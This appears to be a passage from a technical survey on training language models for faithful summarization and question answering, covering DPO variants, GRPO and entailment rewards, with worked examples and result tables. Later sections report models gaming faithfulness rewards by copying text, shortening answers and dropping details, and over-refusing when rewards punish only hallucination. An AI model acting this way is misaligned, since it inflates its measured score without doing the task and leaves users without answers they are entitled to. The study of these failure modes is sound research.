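For relevance, the model learned most from candidates to which it already assigned high probability. It also did better when its initial ranking roughly agreed with the metric's. Adams and colleagues had found the opposite with CLIFF's loss and constructed errors, where the model learned most from faulty versions to which it assigned high probability. They suggest the results differ because the ranking loss acts directly on output probabilities. If the model's ranking is badly wrong, the loss forces large changes, which may damage its ability to write. But the two sets of experiments also used different metrics, so the loss may not be the reason.

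Wide score gaps between candidates worked better than narrow ones. This makes sense if the metric is noisy, because it may put two candidates with almost the same score in the wrong order, and the ranking loss would enforce that order anyway. Ye and colleagues discard pairs on which metrics disagree, which guards against the same mistake.

Another rule, with an aim similar to EFactSum's, selected the four candidates whose rankings by relevance and faithfulness agreed most. It gave the largest gain in faithfulness, 0.151, but a relevance gain of only 0.049. Adams and colleagues point out that the average of the two, 0.100, is well above the 0.059 for a typical rule. But it is barely above the 0.096 from taking the shortest candidates, which requires no faithfulness metric. Most of these gains come from the hospital records, whose references are the noisiest. On the biomedical papers, the average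 gain across the 14 rules was 0.027 for relevance and 0.001 for faithfulness.

None of these runs ordered the candidates by faithfulness, so the same rules may not be best for a method like FactGen. They do provide another example of ordering candidates by similarity to the reference. Chemists checked 25 abstracts from each model and ranked those from the relevance-trained model as the most relevant. Its abstracts averaged 1.67 intrinsic errors, down from 2.00 with ordinary fine-tuning, but extrinsic errors rose from 1.24 to 1.43. Adams and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to imitate human abstracts, which sometimes contain knowledge from outside the paper.

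## From ranking losses to preference optimization

The ranking losses of BRIO and SLiC came from summarization research. Researchers training general assistants on human preferences soon developed a closely related loss, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of outputs for the same source, one preferred and one rejected. The loss works the same way whatever the reason for the preference, so its effect on faithfulness depends on where the pairs come from.

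### The DPO loss

Training on human preferences had usually meant reinforcement learning, with the goal of raising a reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a much simpler loss serves the same goal. The ideal model for that goal has a known form:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

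Here $p_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly the copy holds the new model back, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible output. But it is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it drops out of the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues also assume that people prefer $y_+$ to $y_-$ with probability $\sigma(r_+ - r_-)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Putting the model in training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$ and maximizing the probability of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss:

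$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{p_0(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{p_0(y_- \mid x)}$$

(Most papers call the frozen copy the reference model, although it has nothing to do with reference summaries.)

Suppose a model assigns a log-probability of −20 to a faithful output and −18 to an unfaithful one. The table compares the DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ with SLiC's pairwise loss, a hinge loss with a margin of 1 and no length normalization.

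| State of the model | Faithful | Unfaithful | DPO loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −18 | 0.693 | 3 |
| Order reversed | −19 | −21 | 0.513 | 0 |
| Small shift | −19.5 | −18.5 | 0.644 | 2 |
| Both less probable | −30 | −32 | 0.513 | 0 |

In the second row, the faithful output has gained 1 relative to the frozen copy and the unfaithful one has lost 3, so $m$ is 4 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.4) = 0.513$. The hinge loss is already zero, so its gradient is zero too. DPO's gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.40 and never reaches zero. This weighting seems to matter, since Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could cause the model to degenerate.

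The hinge loss compares the model's probabilities for the two outputs, while DPO compares each output's probability with its probability under the frozen copy. The DPO loss therefore starts at 0.693 for every pair, even if the model already ranks the pair correctly. In the third row, the DPO loss has fallen although the model still gives the unfaithful output the higher probability. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), DPO often leaves this kind of mismatch between its implied rewards and the model's probabilities.

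The last row shows a danger common to both losses. The faithful output has become far less probable, but both losses are the same as in the second row because the gap between the two outputs is the same. BRIO counters this by adding a likelihood loss on the reference. DPO has only the frozen copy, which does not prevent both probabilities from falling together. This weakness is consistent with the results in PretrainRL, where DPO alone did poorly and adding a next-token loss fixed the problem.

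Two other methods combine features of both families. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, kept SLiC's hinge and likelihood term but chose the better output by human preference instead of similarity to a reference. *SimPO* (2024) drops the frozen copy from DPO and uses average log-probabilities per token, much as BRIO does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SimPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_+|}\log p_\theta(y_+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_-|}\log p_\theta(y_- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

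The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin, the third difference from DPO that *RainbowPO* (2024) lists.

| Loss | Curve | Length normalization | What holds the model back |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | Hinge | Yes | Likelihood loss on the reference |
| SLiC-HF | Hinge | No | Likelihood loss on the reference or the best candidate |
| DPO | Logistic | No | Frozen copy |
| SimPO | Logistic | Yes | No separate term |

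*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) objects that SimPO's margin keeps driving the probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs apart whether or not the facts support the preferred one. That is true, but it applies to every loss in the table, because they all get their information about faithfulness only from the preference pairs.

### Why general human preferences are not enough

The easiest pairs to obtain come from people who compared two outputs for overall quality. Much of this work uses TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. Zhao and colleagues used SLiC-HF to train a model on 64,000 human comparisons from this dataset. Raters chose its summary as the best of four for 73 of 100 posts. But they judged 96.6% of its summaries factual, compared with 94.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The summaries also grew from about 24 words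 to 38.

Ye and colleagues found a clear loss of faithfulness after reinforcement learning on general human preferences. On TL;DR, AlignScore (on a scale of 0 to 100) fell from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART, from 89.6 to 81.5 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and from 91.4 to 90.2 for LLaMA-3.2-3B. In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) found a smaller drop with DPO on human preferences, from 89.2 to 88.1 for GPT-J. Both groups point out that people who judge overall quality often overlook factual errors.

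### Pairs scored for truth

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) applied DPO to biographies and answers to medical questions. These tasks have no source text to be faithful to, so the goal is factuality. For each prompt, they sampled several responses, scored them, and paired each response with every other, marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. Ten biographies for each of 296 people give up to 45 pairs per person, or about 13,000 in total.

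Both scoring methods begin by having GPT-3.5 split a response into single claims. The first, FActScore, is the share of claims that a Wikipedia article supports. The second needs no outside text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a language model answers it 20 times. If the most common answer appears 15 times, the claim scores 0.75. The score measures how consistently the model answers the question, not whether the claim matches the answer, so the false claim that Ma plays the flute would also score 0.75.

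The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts per response for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Medical, correct | Medical, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

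Training on preference pairs scored against Wikipedia removed more than half of the errors in biographies and nearly half in medical answers, and the responses contained more correct facts than before. Training on pairs scored by confidence also reduced errors, but the responses contained slightly fewer correct facts.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to train the model and to produce these test results, so they also hired people to check the outputs of a similarly trained Llama 1. In biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85% by human count, about the same increase as with FActScore. In medical answers, it rose from 66% to 84% by human count and from 53% to 81% by FActScore. The gain is real, though FActScore overstated it for medical answers. The responses also became plainer and less conversational.

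The Wikipedia check would measure faithfulness if it used the supplied source instead of the Wikipedia article. Confidence scores are harder to adapt, because a model can be confident about a fact that isn't in the source.

### Pairs from different ways of generating

Choi and colleagues built preference pairs without scoring the summaries. Their method, model-based preference optimization (MPO), uses the fact that beam search usually gives more faithful summaries than random sampling. For each source, it treats the beam search output as preferred and a sampled output as rejected. For GPT-J, they sampled at a temperature of 5, which raises the probability of unlikely tokens enough to produce near-nonsense. The sampled summaries had an average AlignScore of 24.7, compared with 89.2 for beam search.

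The table shows what happened when Choi and colleagues trained GPT-J on TL;DR with other combinations.

| Preferred | Rejected | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 89.21 | 26.74 |
| Beam search | Sampling | 91.61 | 26.10 |
| Greedy search | Sampling | 90.57 | 26.87 |
| Sampling | Beam search | 87.59 | 27.24 |
| Beam search | Greedy search | 51.96 | 0.87 |

MPO's standard pairs raised AlignScore by 2.4 points. Training the model to prefer the near-nonsense output in each pair lowered the score by only 1.6 points, which suggests that such unequal pairs have a modest effect in either direction. When beam search outputs were paired with greedy search outputs, the model stopped producing usable summaries. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two outputs, but the preference labels are also doubtful, because beam search often has no real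 advantage over greedy search on a given article.

On other models and on XSum, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 4.6 points. Choi and colleagues also had people compare MPO with DPO trained on human preferences, using 100 posts. MPO won 51% of the time, but that figure means little because the researchers had picked 50 posts on which AlignScore favored MPO and 50 on which it favored DPO. People agreed with AlignScore in 69 of the 100 cases, which is a more useful result.

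MPO can be repeated for several rounds, with each round's beam search outputs used as the next round's preferred summaries. This raised faithfulness further by making the summaries more extractive. In one example, the third-round summary was almost a copy of the post's title.

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, looked for rejected outputs that were wrong in more realistic ways. Their method works as follows:

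1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model in the ordinary way on half of the training data.
2. For each source in the other half, generate an unfaithful output one token at a time. With probability $\alpha$, draw the next token from the original pre-trained model, which sees only the output so far. Otherwise draw it from the fine-tuned model, which also sees the source.
3. Train the fine-tuned model with DPO, with the human-written reference as the preferred output and the mixed one as the rejected output.

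The pre-trained model contributes what is generally likely rather than what the source supports. In one of the paper's examples, a patient record lists the treatment only as antibiotics. A sentence saying the patient received amoxicillin is plausible, since doctors often prescribe it for pneumonia, but the record does not support it.

The table gives results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on news (XSum), chat conversations (SAMSum) and medical articles (PubMed).

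| Training | XSum AlignScore | SAMSum AlignScore | PubMed AlignScore | XSum ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.25 | 80.66 | 46.89 | 34.92 |
| CLIFF | 57.46 | 81.30 | 45.64 | 35.58 |
| SCOPE | 65.10 | 83.67 | 58.17 | 27.58 |

CLIFF, designed for smaller encoder-decoder models, barely helped here. SCOPE's gains were much larger, and on XSum it also raised FactCC from 74.6 to 89.1 and QuestEval from 32.0 to 38.8. Five annotators also compared 125 of SCOPE's descriptions of Wikipedia tables with those from ordinary fine-tuning, and found SCOPE's more faithful in 40.0% of cases and less faithful in 15.2%.

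SCOPE improves faithfulness on XSum even though its preferred outputs are the dataset's own references, most of which contain unsupported content. This is probably because the rejected outputs contain much more of it, so the model learns to avoid ignoring the source, and this outweighs what it learns from the references. The seven-point drop in ROUGE-L fits this explanation, because it shows the model moving away from the references even though training prefers them.

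Duong and colleagues got the best results with a mixing rate $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6. When $\alpha$ is low, the rejected output closely resembles what the model would write anyway. Training then lowers the probability of both outputs, as in the last row of the worked example, and the text becomes repetitive. When $\alpha$ is high, the rejected output is so obviously wrong that the model learns almost nothing from it.

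### Factuality labels and inserted hallucinations

Researchers can also repair existing preference data. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which annotators might prefer a confident answer naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to the correct one-word answer, "Canberra". DPO would then train the model to give the wrong answer.

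Their method, F-DPO, had GPT-4o-mini label each response in a general preference dataset as factual or hallucinated. They added hallucinated versions of correct responses, for about 45,000 pairs in total. If the preferred response was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the two. They also added a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{F\text{-}DPO} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta (m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

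$\Delta h$ is 1 if the preferred response is factual and the rejected one hallucinated, and 0 if both have the same label. The main experiments used $\lambda = 100$. With $\beta = 0.1$ as in the earlier example, a pair with $\Delta h = 1$ and $m = 4$ would have a loss of 9.6 instead of 0.513, and its gradient weight would be almost 1 instead of 0.40. The penalty thus nearly cancels DPO's weighting for these pairs, although Rafailov and colleagues had thought that weighting important for stability. Chaduvula and colleagues nonetheless report that responses stayed about as helpful, except for a slight decline in one model.

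The table gives the share of responses to which GPT-4o-mini gave a factuality score below 5 out of 10.

| Model | Before | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

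Standard DPO made five of the seven models worse, which is further evidence against relying on general preferences. F-DPO beat standard DPO every time, but Gemma-2-2B was still worse than before any preference training. Both parts of F-DPO contributed. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 3.6% with swapping alone, 3.2% with the penalty alone, and 0.8% with both.

GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and judged the results, so the models may have learned some of its mistakes. TruthfulQA, which has fixed answers, gives a more independent check. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on TruthfulQA questions with one correct choice from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%. Like those of Tian and colleagues, these results are about world facts and do not show whether F-DPO would make a summary more faithful to its source.

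Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, applied DPO to summaries directly. They used a correct summary as the preferred output and had a language model corrupt it to make the rejected one. The model replaced names and other details with false ones, then paraphrased one or more sentences to add unsupported information. The table gives the share of statements in the finished models' summaries that GPT-4o classified as faithful.

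| Qwen2.5 model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrinks from 0.04 to nothing as the models grow. This may be because the larger models had little room to improve, rather than because of their size. SCOPE raised AlignScore on XSum by about nine points for both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, which started at only 56 or 57.

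The kind of error in the rejected summaries also mattered. When they contained only false details, the smallest model scored 0.71, lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a small amount of unsupported information gave the best score, 0.77, but adding a large amount left the score at 0.71. Lakara and colleagues suggest that a heavily altered summary differs in style as well as content, so the model learns the style. Using three rejected summaries per source instead of one lowered the smallest model's score to 0.73 or 0.74 and made almost no difference to the 3-billion-parameter model.

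### Near-identical pairs and two weak metrics

Ye and colleagues did the opposite of MPO and trained on pairs of nearly identical outputs. Each pair contained either the two most probable beam search outputs or the best beam search output and the greedy one. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, training on the second kind of pair had ruined GPT-J.

When two outputs begin with the same words, DPO gets no training signal from those words, because their context is also the same and their log-probabilities cancel in $m$. If one summary has "Former Arsenal midfielder Arteta" and the other "Former Arsenal midfielder Wenger", the signal begins at the name. A close pair therefore focuses training on the words that differ, but if the label is wrong, it trains the model just as directly toward the error.

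MPO's labels are unreliable for such pairs. On XSum, BART's best beam search output had an average AlignScore of 61.9 and its second-best 61.5, so always preferring the first is not much better than tossing a coin. Ye and colleagues labeled each pair with two fast metrics instead:

1. SBERTScore compares vectors that represent the sentences of the summary and of the source.
2. The learned version of SummaC estimates whether the source entails the summary.
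3. Each metric votes for the summary it scores higher. Using votes avoids having to put the two metrics' scores on a common scale.
4. Only pairs on which both metrics agree go into DPO training. This filter removed between 27% and 37% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset.

Keeping only the pairs on which two metrics agree can make the labels more accurate. Suppose each metric picks the more faithful summary 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 56.25% of pairs and both wrong on 6.25%, so they agree on 62.5%, and 90% of the labels on those pairs are correct. Real metrics share some of their mistakes, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

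The next table shows how much the type of pair and the labels each contributed for BART on XSum. AlignScore was 61.9 before preference training. Similarity is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Pair | Similarity | AlignScore, MPO labels | AlignScore, two metrics agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and second-best from beam search | 94.0 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Beam search and greedy search | 82.6 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Beam search and sampling | 34.9 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

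Better labels helped with every type of pair. Close pairs worked much better than distant ones with these labels, although distant pairs had worked best with MPO's labels. Similarity may not be the only cause of the collapse that Choi and colleagues saw, because AlignScore fell sharply with the greedy pairs in the middle row but not with the even more similar pairs in the first row.

Ye and colleagues trained four models in this way. The table gives each model's AlignScore before and after training, using the better of the two types of close pair for that model.

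| Model | XSum before | XSum after | TL;DR before | TL;DR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 90.9 |

Every score rose, but BART gained 24.7 points on XSum and LLaMA only 2.6. BART and GPT-J had already gone through ordinary fine-tuning on each dataset's references, while LLaMA and DeepSeek received only an instruction to summarize. Much of BART's gain on XSum may therefore come from undoing what it had learned from noisy references. Ye and colleagues suspect a further problem for DeepSeek, a reasoning model, because the metrics score only the final summary and miss errors in the reasoning before it.

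The stronger models also show most clearly why one metric is not enough. This table gives XSum AlignScores for pairs of beam search outputs.

| Model | Before | SBERTScore only | SummaC only | Both, all pairs | Both, agreed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

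Across both datasets and both types of close pair, training with a single metric left the model less faithful than before in 13 of 32 runs. All but one of those runs involved LLaMA or DeepSeek. When both summaries are already mostly faithful, which one a metric scores higher probably depends more on wording than on errors, so the labels are mostly noise. With two metrics, no run ended below its starting point, even without the filter.

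Without the filter, a disputed pair apparently enters training with both labels. The sum of its two losses, $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ and $-\log\sigma(-\beta m)$, is lowest at $m = 0$, where the model has not moved from the frozen copy. Disputed pairs therefore pull the model toward the frozen copy rather than cancelling out. Dropping them improved AlignScore in 11 of 16 comparisons. The five exceptions were all for BART and GPT-J, and four were on TL;DR, where a smaller training set may have hurt more than the cleaner labels helped.

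Neither AlignScore nor FactCC supplied training labels, and FactCC rose for all four models on both datasets. But AlignScore and SummaC are both entailment metrics and may miss the same errors. Ye and colleagues did not have people check the summaries, and a language-model judge of overall quality usually preferred the summaries the models wrote before training. They had also tried using metric scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, but this often destroyed abilities the model already had unless both the model and the metric were large.

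## Reinforcement learning with faithfulness rewards

Most preference training uses pairs collected before it begins. As the model changes, its outputs resemble those pairs less and less, so the pairs can't correct mistakes it develops later. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new outputs throughout training. A metric gives each output a reward, and training makes those with higher rewards more probable. The model can therefore learn from its current mistakes, but training can also reinforce outputs that the metric overrates.

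### The objective and GRPO

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) states the usual objective, which is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $y$ is an output sampled from the current model $p_\theta$ for source $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $p_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL term is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_0)$ over the current model's outputs, so it penalizes drift from the starting model. If an output has a log-probability of −18 under the current model and −20 under the frozen copy, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, which reduces a reward of 0.9 to 0.7. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective.

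Training also needs a baseline that shows whether a reward is good or bad for that source. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which most recent work uses, saves that memory and computation. It samples several outputs for the same source and turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

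where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model writes four summaries of the article about Lampard's goals and an entailment model supplies the rewards. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.37.

| Output | Reward | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampard outscored Carrick | 1.0 | +0.4 | +1.07 |
| Lampard scored more than Carrick | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.53 |
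| Lampard scored many goals | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gerrard outscored Carrick | 0.0 | −0.6 | −1.60 |

Every token in an output gets that output's advantage, so training raises the probability of "outscored" in the first summary and lowers it in the last. The advantages depend only on relative rewards, so they would be the same if all four rewards were a tenth as large. GRPO therefore reinforces the least bad outputs even when the whole group is bad. If all four rewards were equal, the model would learn nothing from the group.

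To keep any one batch from changing the model too much, each token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the output. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in the first summary gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%.

### An entailment reward for summaries

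Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) ran the main early test of this approach in summarization, reported in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They started from an 11-billion-parameter T5 model fine-tuned on XSum in the usual way. An entailment model of the same size estimated the probability that the article entailed the finished summary, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11, and 0.01 gives −4.61, so the penalty for clearly unsupported summaries is large. The reinforcement learning stage needs no reference summaries.

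Roit and colleagues weighted the entailment reward by $1-\alpha$ and the KL penalty by $\alpha$. They trained one model with $\alpha = 0.1$ and another with $\alpha = 0.2$, equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.11 and 0.25. They also sampled the first model's outputs at a higher temperature, so the two models differ in more than the penalty. For comparison, they used the same entailment model to filter the references before ordinary fine-tuning.

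The next table combines their automatic and human results. Q² is a question-based faithfulness metric, coverage is the percentage of the summary's words that also appear in the article, and length is in tokens. The last two columns give the percentage of "yes" answers from three people who each judged 100 summaries.

| Training | Entailed | Q² | ROUGE-L | Coverage | Length | Supported (human) | Salient (human) |
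|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 41.1 | 37.6 | 68.9 | 21.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Filtered references | 74.5 | 43.0 | 36.2 | 69.2 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 61.3 |
| Reinforcement, stronger penalty | 83.2 | 48.4 | 37.3 | 72.1 | 20.1 | 39.0 | 70.6 |
| Reinforcement, weaker penalty | 94.7 | 54.8 | 34.8 | 75.0 | 17.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 |

Training with the weaker penalty more than doubled the share of summaries that human raters considered supported. That is a large gain for XSum, where the same raters considered only 23.6% of the references supported. Using the entailment model to reward new outputs helped much more than using it to filter old references.

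The entailment model also accepted far more of the summaries than the raters did, 94.7% compared with 56.6%. Of 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 had a small addition such as a name, number, place or job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article gave no title for him. The entailment model had accepted most of these summaries, perhaps because it relied on world knowledge, and training on its reward can't remove the errors it misses.

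As the penalty weakens, the summaries also become shorter and less detailed. Their length fell by 18% and their ROUGE-L score by nearly three points. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the entailment verdict on a summary changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as the crime for which two people were arrested, and in 13 it had chosen a broader phrase, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Copying increased only a little. A measure of the average length of copied passages rose from 0.79 to 0.98, still below CLIFF's 1.21.

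This was a good trade-off for one-sentence summaries, since the raters also found the shorter ones more salient and concise. It was less good for the smallest of three T5 models trained with identical settings, which had 220 million parameters and ended up writing summaries half as long as the references.

On Reddit posts, the entailment reward raised the share of entailed summaries from 94.1% to 99.4%. An earlier model trained on general human preferences reached 94.6%, with summaries about ten tokens longer. DPO with general preferences likewise did little to improve faithfulness.

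### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

Longer answers give a model more ways to raise its reward. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of answer sentences that a checker marked as supported. The table gives results on ASQA, a dataset of questions that call for long answers. An "empty" sentence is one that the checker marks as supported when given only the question, such as "The song was released." Exact match is the share of expected short answers that appear in the output. Length is in words, and the other figures are percentages.

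| Training | Reward | Exact match | Length | Copied words | Refusals | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| Penalty on copying | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |

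Plain GRPO almost maximized the reward with 14-word answers that were mostly copied and missed much of what the question asked for. The KL penalty stopped the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled. Penalizing copying directly made the model decline nearly two thirds of the questions. Training with DPO on fixed preference pairs also made the model copy more.

Copying pays because a copied sentence is almost always supported. If $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the source supports, and $\rho$ is now the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

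$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one set of human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of self-written ones were unsupported. A model with these error rates would raise its share of supported sentences from 87.8% to 98.1% by switching from writing every sentence itself to copying every sentence, without any improvement in its own writing.

### Why minimizing hallucination favors refusal

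Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *FaithRL* that a model trained only to minimize hallucination will end up refusing every question, which is the extreme case of a safe but useless answer. They count an output as correct if it gives the right answer, or if it declines a question that the supplied documents can't answer. They count declining an answerable question as a miss, and everything else, including any wrong answer, as a hallucination.

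When the reward only penalizes hallucinations, refusing is always the safer choice, because a refusal never counts as a hallucination and any attempt by an imperfect model carries some risk of one. Rewarding only correctness teaches the model to guess every time, because a guess is sometimes right and a wrong answer is not penalized.

In this example, a model is asked 100 answerable questions, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. It has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 30% chance for each hard one. The last three columns give the total reward under three schemes.

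| Behavior | Correct | Hallucinated | Refused | +1 if correct | −1 if hallucinated | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 66 | 34 | 0 | 66 | −34 | 0 |
| Answer only the easy ones | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 | −6 | 14.4 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FaithRL takes its rewards from the starting model's rate of correct answers, $x_0$, and its rate of hallucinations, $y_0$:

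$$r = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{if correct} \\ 0 & \text{if a miss} \\ -x_0 & \text{if a hallucination} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the starting model answers everything, so $x_0$ is 0.66 and $y_0$ is 0.34. Answering only the easy questions then gives a total of 54 × 0.34 − 6 × 0.66 = 14.4, the best of the three.

Under this scheme, attempting an answerable question increases the expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds $x_0/(x_0+y_0)$, which is 66% here. For a model that starts with 67.8% correct and 16.2% hallucinated answers, the threshold is 81%, so a better starting model needs a higher chance of being right to justify answering. Gui and colleagues see it as an advantage that nobody has to choose the numbers by hand. But the threshold does not depend on the harm a wrong answer would cause, which is usually greater in medicine than in trivia.

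They trained two models on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents, and tested them on it and two similar datasets. Some questions are missing a necessary document, and the right response to these is "I don't know". Their main score is a form of the training reward, so the separate rates of correct answers and hallucinations are more informative. The table averages these rates over the three datasets, and the remaining responses are misses. TruthRL, a rival method, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a miss and −1 for a hallucination. CRaFT is supervised training on examples of refusal.

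| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Hallucinated | Missed | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Hallucinated | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 30.4 | 7.3 | 67.8 | 16.2 | 16.0 |
| CRaFT | 57.1 | 10.4 | 32.5 | 58.0 | 8.8 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 80.7 | 16.1 | 3.2 | 82.8 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| TruthRL | 81.2 | 13.1 | 5.7 | 82.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| FaithRL | 84.3 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 82.4 | 7.3 | 10.3 |

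FaithRL had the lowest hallucination rate for both models and lost almost no correct answers. CRaFT's rate was nearly as low, but only because it wrongly refused about a third of all questions. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, found the same trade-off in another kind of supervised refusal training. On trivia questions, this training cut Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers from 40.5% to 5.7%, but also cut its correct answers from 55.5% to 33.5%.

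*REIN* (2026) rewards a model for answering "I don't know" only when none of its sampled attempts at the question is right, so the reward for abstaining depends on the model's current ability. The paper reports that the trained models hallucinated 58% to 72% less than the base models and still attempted 86% to 91% of questions.

### Rewards for single steps and sentences

A right answer can follow from bad reasoning, and a reward for the whole output reinforces both. FaithRL's second component therefore has a verifier compare each reasoning step with the evidence needed for the question. It multiplies the advantage of every token in the step by

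$$M = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A > 0 \text{ and the step is faithful, or } A \leq 0 \text{ and it is not} \\ \alpha & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

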